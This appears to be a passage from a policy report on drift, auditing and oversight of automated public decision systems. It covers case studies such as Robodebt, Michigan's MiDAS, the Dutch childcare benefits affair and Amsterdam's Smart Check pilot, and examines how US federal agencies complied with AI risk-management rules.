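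### From measured drift to actual harm

These studies can measure the size and direction of drift in a particular system quite well. They provide much less evidence about who suffered from it, and finding lasting harm would require following the people affected. Nobody used the surgical models, so their errors hurt no one. The 18,000 additional veterans wrongly flagged neither died nor went into hospital within 90 days. Some may have benefited from extra attention, which may have kept some of them out of hospital. Liu's $660 is a calculation for a typical home, and the study did not trace whether any family lost its home because of its tax bill.

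The studies also can't show what share of all AI systems drift. Hospitals dominate the evidence because researchers study systems with good records and outcomes that are known quickly, here usually within 90 days. A system that refuses people benefits would be hard to study this way if no one later checks who was eligible, though it may be more likely to fail unnoticed. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) adds that most studies of drift had used research data instead of predictions stored by live systems, where data can arrive later or in a different form.

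Selection can bias the results in either direction. Kopanitsa excluded systems that staff had retrained or adjusted, which would leave out any that had drifted badly enough for someone to repair. On the other hand, journal editors may find a failing model more interesting than one that worked as expected. The pandemic also accounts for much of the measured drift, and a study of quieter years might find less. A better estimate would need a random sample from a complete register of deployed systems, with someone checking the labels for each one.

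### Should audits follow the data or the calendar?

Existing laws mostly tie reviews to dates or to changes in the system. Liu argues that changes in the market should instead determine when fairness audits happen. A fixed schedule is too slow when the market changes quickly and wasteful when it changes slowly. The assessor could compare assessed values with recent sales in each part of the market and start a full audit when the results diverge.

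Property tax history supports the general idea. Liu cites research on Detroit, where home values fell faster than assessments and the tax became much more regressive. In Cook County's southern suburbs, by contrast, home values rose.

The Cook County slope took about three years to move from −0.46 to −0.38, so a yearly audit would have recorded the change, but an audit done only at launch or after a modification would have missed it. The sepsis alerts are stronger evidence against yearly audits than the Cook County figures, because the alerts changed within three weeks and a yearly audit would have come six months later on average.

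A more frequent fixed schedule does not necessarily help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) compares schedules for retraining a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Over six years, the unchanged model had an average ranking score of 0.875. Retraining twice a year raised it to 0.893, and retraining four times a year gave 0.892. The unchanged model deteriorated mostly between 2020 and 2022, so much of the extra work in other years probably gained little. Retraining isn't the same as an audit, but both take staff time, and under a fixed schedule some of that work can fall in years when it is less needed.

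Liu expects the argument to apply wherever a model's outputs stay fixed while parts of a market move at different speeds, as with insurance premiums and loan terms. But homes in Cook County sell all the time, in rich and poor areas, so the prices buyers pay give the assessor new labels every month without any investigation. Such a source of labels is unusual, and lenders and benefits agencies don't have one.

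Such organisations would have to rely on indirect signs, like the number of flags in each group, missing data or layoffs in a particular industry. These signs have the same weaknesses as other monitoring without labels. For example, a trigger based only on diverging house prices would have prompted an audit in the southern suburbs while the tax was becoming fairer.

The surgical models were already updated in response to the data rather than on a fixed schedule, but the accuracy gap between Black and White patients in the pneumonia model still grew. The monitor measured calibration across all patients, so an alarm depended mainly on calibration in the largest groups. A trigger meant to protect fairness has to measure each group separately, which again raises the problem of small numbers.

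Liu acknowledges that nobody has shown that a market-based trigger works better than a yearly audit. An organisation could test this by replaying several years of its own records under both rules, with the same number of audits for each, and counting the wrong decisions that would have gone undetected under each.

Until someone does, it makes sense to combine the two. The invented benefits agency could audit its model at least once a year, regardless of the signs, and sooner if the share of flags in any group changes sharply or many more claims arrive with missing data. The fixed date limits how long an invisible change can last, and the trigger lets the agency investigate a visible one without waiting 11 months.

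## Case reports: public systems that caused lasting harm or were stopped in time

Official inquiries, court rulings and audits can show what a wrong decision did to someone's life, which the long-run studies mostly could not. Three of the best-known failures involved welfare payments: Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, and the Dutch childcare benefits affair. Robodebt and the Michigan system applied fixed rules and would barely count as AI today. The Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases. Amsterdam also trained a model to screen welfare applications but dropped it after a pilot.

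### Robodebt

Robodebt looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the earnings people had reported with their yearly income in tax records. It often spread the yearly income evenly over the year, a method called income averaging, and treated the difference as a debt. An expert who advised the royal commission on the scheme explains the flaw in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Averaging assumes stable earnings, which are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year.

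Suppose a student earns A$26,000 between July and December, then stops working and claims a benefit from January to June. She correctly reports no earnings for those 13 fortnights. Averaging her annual income assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. She owes nothing but now has to find old payslips to prove it.

Australia's robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The average was roughly A$4,300 per person.

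Warnings about Robodebt came early. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite several official inquiries and numerous tribunal decisions against income averaging. The commission's own report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), examines the checks that might have stopped the scheme but "did not or could not": lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner.

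In 2020 the government settled a class action and cut to zero every debt that relied wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator. People who had already paid were therefore owed refunds, but refunds could not repair all the harm. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Australia's prime minister, Albanese, quotes the commission's conclusion that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

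### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency switched on its $47 million system, MiDAS, in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes how it handled suspected fraud:

1. When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. If she did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS recorded that she had committed fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if she wrote that she had not meant to mislead anyone.
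3. MiDAS demanded the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount.
4. If she neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the agency took her tax refund and then part of her wages.

Fraud requires intent, and MiDAS could not determine intent. Many claimants also learned of the accusation only after the appeal deadline had passed. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account the following May, and a year later it demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits.

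The best-known statistic about MiDAS, an error rate of 93%, comes from a state review rather than the state audit. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, and that the state later reviewed some of them and found 93% to be wrong. If the reviewed cases were typical, which cannot be assumed, almost 50,000 findings were wrong. Estimates of the number of people falsely accused range from at least 20,000, in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, to about 40,000, in Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). Cases outnumber people partly because one person could have several.

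According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the Michigan Auditor General's audit, *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS)* (2016), found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that claimants appealed. They reversed, dismissed, changed or sent back the other 92%. Even in disputes that did not involve fraud, judges sided with the agency only 21% of the time. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015.

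Stephen Geskey, an attorney who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded"; his testimony is quoted in a later opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The director turned off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after 22 months, because staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. The US Department of Labor objected to the practice in writing that September.

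By December 2016, the state had repaid $5.4 million. In January 2024, a court approved another $20 million for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. Carr reports that some of the accused had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, and that many still fail credit checks.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority used a learned model to decide which applications for childcare benefits to examine more closely. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The accusations put families into debt and some into poverty, and in 2021 the government resigned.

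The model selected people for checks, but officials and the law determined what happened next. A family could lose its benefit for the entire year over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. The country's highest administrative court upheld this approach until October 2019, so parents could lose even if they appealed in time with a good lawyer. The National Ombudsman had criticised the treatment of 232 families in 2017, two years before the affair became a national scandal. The government later offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each, but this could not undo the years they had spent in debt.

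### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. An investigation can include a demand for bank statements or an unannounced home visit, and can delay payment. More than half of the city's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city first ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-investigated the flagged ones without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model:

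| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants not worth investigating who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows show a disadvantage for non-Dutch applicants, and the last row shows one for Dutch applicants. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

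To do this, it changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. In internal tests, the adjusted model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

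The pilot ran from spring or early summer 2023 to August of that year, and the model processed nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, one employee checked whether each flagged application deserved an investigation, a second carried it out, and a third decided on the benefit. Applicants still faced real investigations, so the pilot was not harmless.

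The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the opposite of the original pattern. It also sent more people for investigation than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing them. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a cut-off score that was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have reduced the flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

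Openresearch Amsterdam, a research site, gives a milder account. It says the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The size of the pilot may explain part of this disagreement. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean that it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, chance would produce a 22% difference or more only about one time in 30.

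Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted to test for another 12 months. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination. By the city's rough estimate, the project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultant.

It is unclear whether applicants are better off. Screening went back to caseworkers, who, in the city's own earlier test, were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The most useful result of the pilot would have been a comparison of the model and caseworkers on the same applications, since both were biased. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model entirely replaced caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not make this comparison, but the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model.

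### What appeals could have revealed

In the three scandals, an accused person could appeal, at least on paper. Michigan's agency even argued that claimants could not sue for damages because unemployment law already gave them a remedy. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) and let the case go ahead.

Grant Bauserman's experience shows why the remedy was inadequate, because his appeal eventually reversed the agency's decision but did not stop the agency from taking his money first. In December 2014 the agency told him that he owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 before resolving it. In September 2015 the agency accepted that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money.

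An agency can also learn from appeals about everyone who received the same kind of decision. In Australia, a tribunal member could cancel one person's debt, and the government could continue averaging everyone else's income. Each appeal the government lost looked like one faulty case. If ten tribunal members cancel debts for the same reason, the fault is almost certainly in the rule, so an agency should record why it lost each appeal as well as how many it lost.

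An alarm of this type needs very little data. Suppose an agency believes that judges will uphold 80% of its fraud findings. If that were true, the chance of their upholding two or fewer of the first ten would be less than 1 in 10,000. At Michigan's actual rate of 8%, they would usually uphold two or fewer. The agency could have known within ten hearings that something was badly wrong, although a backlog of 26,000 cases delays the hearings and therefore the alarm.

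As with the British tribunal figures, the share of appeals that succeed is not the error rate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 fraud findings are correct. If all 100 wrongly accused people appeal and win, and only nine of the others appeal and lose, judges will overturn 92% of the decisions they review, the same share as in Michigan, although only 10% of the findings were wrong. A small number of appeals doesn't show that the findings are accurate either if, as in Michigan, many people learn of the accusation too late. When the success rate is high, the agency should therefore investigate a random sample of people who never appealed, and stop collecting money until it has the results.

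It is less clear that the officials lacked such a measure. Michigan's audit appeared six months after the automatic decisions had stopped, too late to help. But in Australia, the tribunals had ruled against averaging so often that officials hardly needed a percentage to see the problem. The scheme continued because nobody with the power to stop it acted on those rulings.

### Failures that a monitor would have missed

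Robodebt is the clearest case against relying on monitoring. The royal commission found that the scheme did not comply with the income calculation rules in the Social Security Act. Income averaging was unlawful from the start, so monitoring for drift would not have detected the problem. Even a low error rate would not have made the method lawful. The scheme needed a legal review before launch, by someone who could refuse approval.

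Michigan's legal position was less obvious, and a lawyer reviewing MiDAS in 2013 might have approved it. The Department of Labor held that federal rules required a full investigation before any finding of fraud and did not allow an automated system to make the decision. The director of Michigan's agency replied that her staff had searched the manuals and found no such limit. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors in the claimants' lawsuit because the claimants had not shown that the procedures broke clearly established law, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

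MiDAS had other faults that monitoring could easily have found. Government Technology describes records of a major data-import fault, which meant that the system often accused people without all the information it needed. Counting empty fields might have revealed this within days. The agency could also have counted unanswered questionnaires, because if most people accused of a serious offence do not reply, they have probably not seen the questionnaire.

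| Fault | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|
| Robodebt calculated debts by an unlawful method | Legal review before launch |
| MiDAS lacked data that it needed | Weekly count of missing fields |
| MiDAS treated silence as fraud | Share of questionnaires unanswered, and calls to a sample of those people |
| Dutch officials reclaimed a year's benefit over small errors | Review of the law and of typical penalties |
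| Dutch accusations fell mostly on migrant families | Comparison of accusations and confirmed fraud by group |
| Smart Check's bias changed direction | Comparison by group during a limited pilot |

Human review alone would not have fixed these faults. Michigan staff who handled fraud cases by hand applied the same rules as the computer, so even careful staff could reach the same wrong answer. A consulting firm had recommended that an examiner review each of the system's proposed decisions, but it also proposed that examiners who disagreed should need a manager's approval, which would have made agreeing easier.

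Financial incentives may explain more than any missing statistic. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the state budget. The same consultants had urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. This does not prove that anyone kept a faulty system for the income, but an agency under such pressure has little reason to look for wrongful accusations. Some of the power to halt a system should therefore lie outside the agency that collects the money.

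Several things besides monitoring helped Amsterdam stop. The city had chosen its measure of fairness beforehand and limited the number of people exposed. An elected official also expected to be blamed for a biased algorithm, in a country where a similar scandal had just brought down the government. Without that pressure, the city might well have given de Koning the extra year.

In March 2022 Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and their representatives, told the city to abandon the project. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring every applicant was disproportionate. The city removed age and some other variables from the model but went ahead. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that correcting the bias against migrants overall could leave it in place for smaller groups, such as migrant women. The pilot did not settle either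 objection. If the council was right, even equal error rates across all groups would not have justified the system.

### Why these cases became known

These four cases cannot show how often public systems fail, because each became known for unusual reasons. Robodebt and MiDAS harmed enough people to attract lawyers, journalists and politicians. A system that wrongly refused 30 people a year might never attract them. Smart Check is well documented because Amsterdam handed over its code and results when journalists asked. When the same journalists investigated other places, Rotterdam said it had never tested its model for disproportionate flagging of vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency confirmed it had never audited its model for bias.

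Inquiries and newspapers also rarely cover an agency that notices in the first month that it is losing its appeals and corrects the rule. Without such cases for comparison, we cannot say how much ignoring appeals raises the chance of a disaster, and many agencies may ignore them for years without one.

The records also have weaknesses. Inquiries take place after the disaster is known, which makes early warnings seem more obvious than they were among hundreds of other complaints. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled on the claimants' allegations before they had been tested at trial. In Amsterdam, data protection law kept the journalists from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

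## Compliance records and surveys: whether the required review takes place

Australian officials kept Robodebt running despite numerous rulings against it. Rules that require review are meant to make this harder, but they work only if organisations follow them. US federal agencies are a good test of whether organisations do, because M-25-21, the White House memorandum on high-impact AI, gave them until 3 April 2026 to adopt its minimum practices for these systems or stop using them. Agencies must also publish inventories of their AI uses, so outsiders can see some of what they did.

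### The April 2026 deadline

Reporters for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, an article on a news site about government technology, contacted 28 agencies. The replies and the updated inventories varied widely:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or returned them to pre-deployment |
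| Labor | Reported one high-impact use and said it complied |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but listed monitoring as in progress and had not completed an independent review |
| State | Retired one use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| Energy | Changed two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant to "not high-impact" |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Changed a records system to "not high-impact"; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
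| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory and did not reply |

Veterans Affairs had by far the most to do, because its systems include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. But a completed field shows only that someone wrote an answer. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, notes that the department described its safeguards in more detail a year earlier, though she accepts that it may still be applying them.

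Hardly any agency used a waiver. The Department of Energy reported one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it had also classed the tool as not high-impact. Waivers may be rare because an agency has to report them to the White House budget office but can decide by itself that a listed system isn't high-impact.

### What happened after the deadline

The Department of Homeland Security published its update in July, more than three months late. It has over 50 high-impact uses at various stages, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that it had filled in most of the missing information about safeguards. It had also removed some:

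- Customs and Border Protection withdrew the high-impact label from an identity tool for travellers. It gave no reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards.
- Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot", although the tool had been in operation since September 2025. It deleted the safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress".
- ICE listed a translation tool as deployed since June 2025. The previous inventory, published in January 2026, had shown it as not yet deployed.

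The second change matters because small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices. A tool that has run for most of a year is hard to call a short trial, and the new status does not show whether ICE reduced its use.

Other changes seem closer to the rule's purpose. ICE retired a résumé-screening tool and its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people with immigration cases from one to five by how likely they were to abscond. It is not clear that the deadline caused either retirement, and a researcher at the Brookings Institution guessed that the Hurricane Score hadn't helped. The department also reclassified one airport screening tool as high-impact, although it said that an appeal process did not apply to the tool.

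A directive in force since September now lets the Department of Homeland Security's Chief AI Officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026). Waivers must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so the officer should still have to follow M-25-21. Critics quoted in the article object that the directive itself does not require independent review, public notice or an expiry date for waivers.

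The tax authority, the IRS, was also late. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports that in September the agency's inspector general examined five AI uses and found testing documents for only one. The IRS said it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the agency has hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

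### Why relabelling is cheaper than complying

M-25-21 requires its seven minimum practices for a system just above the high-impact threshold and none of them for a system just below it. The agency that pays for these safeguards also decides whether the system counts as high-impact.

Suppose the safeguards would cost the invented benefits agency £200,000 a year, while a memo arguing that its model isn't high-impact would cost £1,000. An auditor has a 10% chance of reading the memo and rejecting it. If the only consequence of rejection is that the agency must then comply, the expected cost of writing the memo is £21,000. Complying from the start would be cheaper only if being caught cost the agency about £1.8 million on top of the safeguards, or if auditors caught almost every wrong label.

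In practice, the consequences of noncompliance seem fairly mild. After audits in September 2026, the IRS and the Small Business Administration agreed to do what the rules had already required. Having to stop using a system would be a stronger sanction, but the July inventory does not suggest that Homeland Security switched off every system whose compliance was incomplete in April.

Smaller steps would weaken the incentive to argue a system down to a lower level. If the agency's duties rose in four steps of £50,000 instead of one of £200,000, moving a system down one step would save only a quarter as much, but there would be three more boundaries to argue about. Canada's four levels work partly like this, although the requirement for a human decision still takes effect all at once at Level III.

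### When the lower label is right

Some first labels were probably wrong. Copilot is a general office assistant, and an employee who uses it to summarise a meeting isn't deciding anyone's rights. The same could be true of a records system. Officials who are unsure what a new rule covers may apply the label too widely at first and correct it when they look again before a deadline. The timing of the changes at Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency is as consistent with this explanation as with evasion.

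The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, thinks agencies often label AI uses as high-impact when they are not. In an August 2026 memo, it advised agencies that most uses of AI in hiring, including support for evaluating applicants, are generally not high-impact. Its chief information officer wrote that the memo was meant to help "overly cautious" agencies, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). NASA similarly says that it first identified three uses in its inventory as possibly high-impact but concluded after assessment that they were not, and that most of its systems are still in research.

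Government-wide figures show no mass relabelling of AI uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 uses across the two inventories by agency and name. Of those labelled as affecting rights or safety under the Biden-era rules, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Eight other uses gained the label for the first time.

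Downgrades outnumbered upgrades by more than one might expect from random corrections alone. Cautious first labels would also produce this imbalance, and the change in the test may have contributed. Brookings describes the earlier test as covering uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, which is broader than the newer test of serving as a principal basis for them, although FedScoop treats the two definitions as relatively similar. The match also misses any system that an agency renamed.

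The published reason is often the best available evidence about a single change. Outsiders can dispute Homeland Security's explanation that one downgraded tool only searches visa records, but the entries on the travellers' identity tool were deleted, leaving no explanation to examine.

### "Principal basis" and the person who reviews

More than half of the 32 downgrades rested on the argument that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies also reported 110 uses in 2025 that the rules presumed to be high-impact but officials had decided were not, many for the same reason.

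The Department of Health and Human Services labelled only two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact, and neither was deployed. Homeland Security labelled 23% of its uses high-impact, Justice 36% and Veterans Affairs 59%. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* describes one of the health department's unlabelled systems. The department's refugee office receives hundreds of forms a day raising concerns about the safety of children released from its care, and has too few staff to keep up. In 2024 the department listed an AI tool that would sort the forms and recommend which to handle first, and marked it as affecting safety. The 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool that extracts facts from the forms and checks whether they are complete, but the entry does not mention prioritizing them. The department decided that this tool was not high-impact.

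If the office removed the ranking, the tool now has less influence over which child gets help first, and a lower label may be justified. But if staff read the extracted facts instead of the full form, a missed sentence about violence could have the same effect as a low ranking. The department's published two-sentence justification is not enough to tell which is true.

The personnel office's memo sets a stricter test than "a human makes the final decision". Under the memo, AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision when an official *independently* reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result. This is a sensible description of what reviewers should do, but they may not do it. The caseworkers in Los Angeles had the questions in front of them and still followed many wrong suggestions. An agency that relies on this exemption could publish how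 many planted errors its reviewers catch.

Froude (2026), of the advocacy group Democracy Forward, argues in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* that such independence is a myth, because people cannot unsee a system's output. This general claim goes too far, since the child welfare teams in the American field study did disagree with their algorithm. Her example of surveillance towers at the border is stronger. The towers detect objects, classify whether they are people and alert agents. Homeland Security says the towers aren't high-impact because they merely raise alerts. But agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts largely determine where they go. An agent can check an alert on arrival but has no way to review what the tower did not flag.

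Staff cuts make independent review harder to provide. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency in that position can't also cite careful human review as a reason to avoid the other safeguards.

Friedler suggests asking whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all, which is easier to determine. That test would close the loophole but also cover many trivial uses, such as software that corrects the spelling in a refusal letter. It would therefore need lighter duties for systems with little effect, much as Canada has at Level I.

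### New York City's law on hiring tools

Private employers face the same kind of choice under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does.

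The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. The New York State Comptroller examined its work in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three-quarters went to the wrong place.

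The 17 cases are only potential violations, since a company without a published audit might not be using a tool that the law covers. Still, the difference between one and 17 shows how much the result depends on who checks and how thoroughly. Two complaints reveal very little about compliance, because a rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software ranked her or that its audit is missing. A candidate who found out would probably have failed to reach the right office by phone.

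### Hospitals without a clear duty to monitor

American hospitals have no single rule like M-25-21. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that three federal health agencies had inconsistent standards. It also found too little continuous monitoring and a failure to analyse bias in subgroups. Hospitals' practices after launch therefore depend largely on their own habits.

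For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts: ten specialists in clinical data systems, three computer scientists, three clinicians and five experts in law or ethics. Nearly all of them discussed drift or problems caused by poor data and design. Most could describe particular failures, but people had discovered nearly all of these by chance or through improvised checks. The interviewers found no example of a well-funded, structured maintenance plan, even at large academic hospitals.

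One senior informatics officer recalled that about five years earlier nobody monitored anything, so the officer's institution began by asking for a check at least once a year. Another participant had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. The fault came to light only because a researcher thought the data made no sense. The system was not described as AI, but clinical models depend on this kind of data. A yearly check would have found the fault after six months on average, no sooner than the researcher did.

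Owens and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum, because many professions help to introduce a model but none clearly has the job of maintaining it. They add that hospitals may also have a self-interested reason not to measure their models' errors. Hospitals are not always held liable for harm they say they never knew about, and measuring errors may reveal problems they would then have to fix. Several participants also said institutions feared being "left behind" if they slowed down to check.

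The interviews are better evidence of why monitoring fails than of how often it does. The researchers found the 21 participants through personal contacts, academic websites and recommendations from other participants, and all were involved in academic research. Small hospitals with no such staff may monitor even less. But people who agree to an interview about maintenance may be unusually aware of its failures, and a sample this small could easily miss a hospital with a good routine.

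### What practitioners say stands in the way

A much larger group raised similar problems with the US standards institute NIST. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the comments by theme. The obstacles that they report across all types of monitoring include:

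- companies share too little information about data, model components and incidents;
- organisations struggle to hire people who understand AI and to expand monitoring quickly;
- incentives and culture within organisations can work against it;
- methods and tools that people trust are lacking.

Detecting drift was one of the more specific difficulties. Participants also had not settled who should monitor, how often, or how much of the work software can do without a person checking it. Rules that require monitoring "on a scheduled basis" therefore leave organisations to decide how often to monitor, which specialists haven't settled either.

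A list of workshop themes doesn't show which obstacle is most common, and NIST concentrated more on generative AI, such as chatbots, than on models that score claims. But the obstacles call for different remedies. An agency that lacks a method needs guidance, and better software would also help it. Software would probably do little for an agency that prefers not to know, which needs someone from outside to check.

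### What inventories leave out

Brookings found that agencies had left out some required information about safeguards for more than 85% of their deployed high-impact uses in 2025. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply and may have had safeguards they did not report, so this figure does not measure how many uses broke the rules. IRS staff told their inspector general that they had checked the quality of their data but had not prioritized writing down the procedures. Without records, nobody else can confirm or repeat the checks.

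An inventory can also be complete before the required reviews are, because an entry of "in progress" fills in the field. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* reports that in February GAO found the required information in Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory. Yet FedScoop reported that the same inventory showed ICE still working on the impact assessment for Mobile Fortify, an app its agents were already using to identify people from photographs.

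Public inventories leave out some AI systems. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses in the IRS's own inventory in June 2025, of which 65 were too sensitive to publish or were exempt as research. Accounting Today's *IRS AI projects fall by the wayside due to staff cuts* reports that this internal inventory also lacked several tools that officials said the agency had contracted for to help build criminal cases. The FBI has 139 approved uses, more than double the number in its public inventory, FedScoop reports. Secrecy may be justified for some of these uses, but a tool that helps build a criminal case has a high rights impact, so the public record is least complete for systems whose review matters a great deal.

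Inventories can also overcount AI uses. GAO examined the two cybersecurity uses that Homeland Security had listed in an earlier inventory and found that one was not AI. Counting entries is therefore a poor way to compare agencies or years. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425 in one year mostly because it began to report research projects.

### What an outside audit adds

The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact AI uses by the April deadline. Its inspector general then found a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot was not high-impact, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent, and the inspector general disagreed, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency had not listed the pilot in its inventory, so readers of the inventory could not have questioned the managers' classification.

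The pilot did appear in federal contracting documents, as a $300,000 deal with the software company Palantir signed in January. Auditors who start from contracts instead of inventories could find more such systems. Brookings reports that contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed uses for which agencies gave this information. A search of contracts would still miss systems that agencies build themselves, so auditors would have to ask the staff who use those systems.

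A few auditors could check the labels. Suppose 11 of the 110 uses that agencies cleared of the high-impact label should have kept it. An auditor who examined 20 of the 110 at random would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Random selection matters because agencies would otherwise prepare the files they expect an auditor to open.

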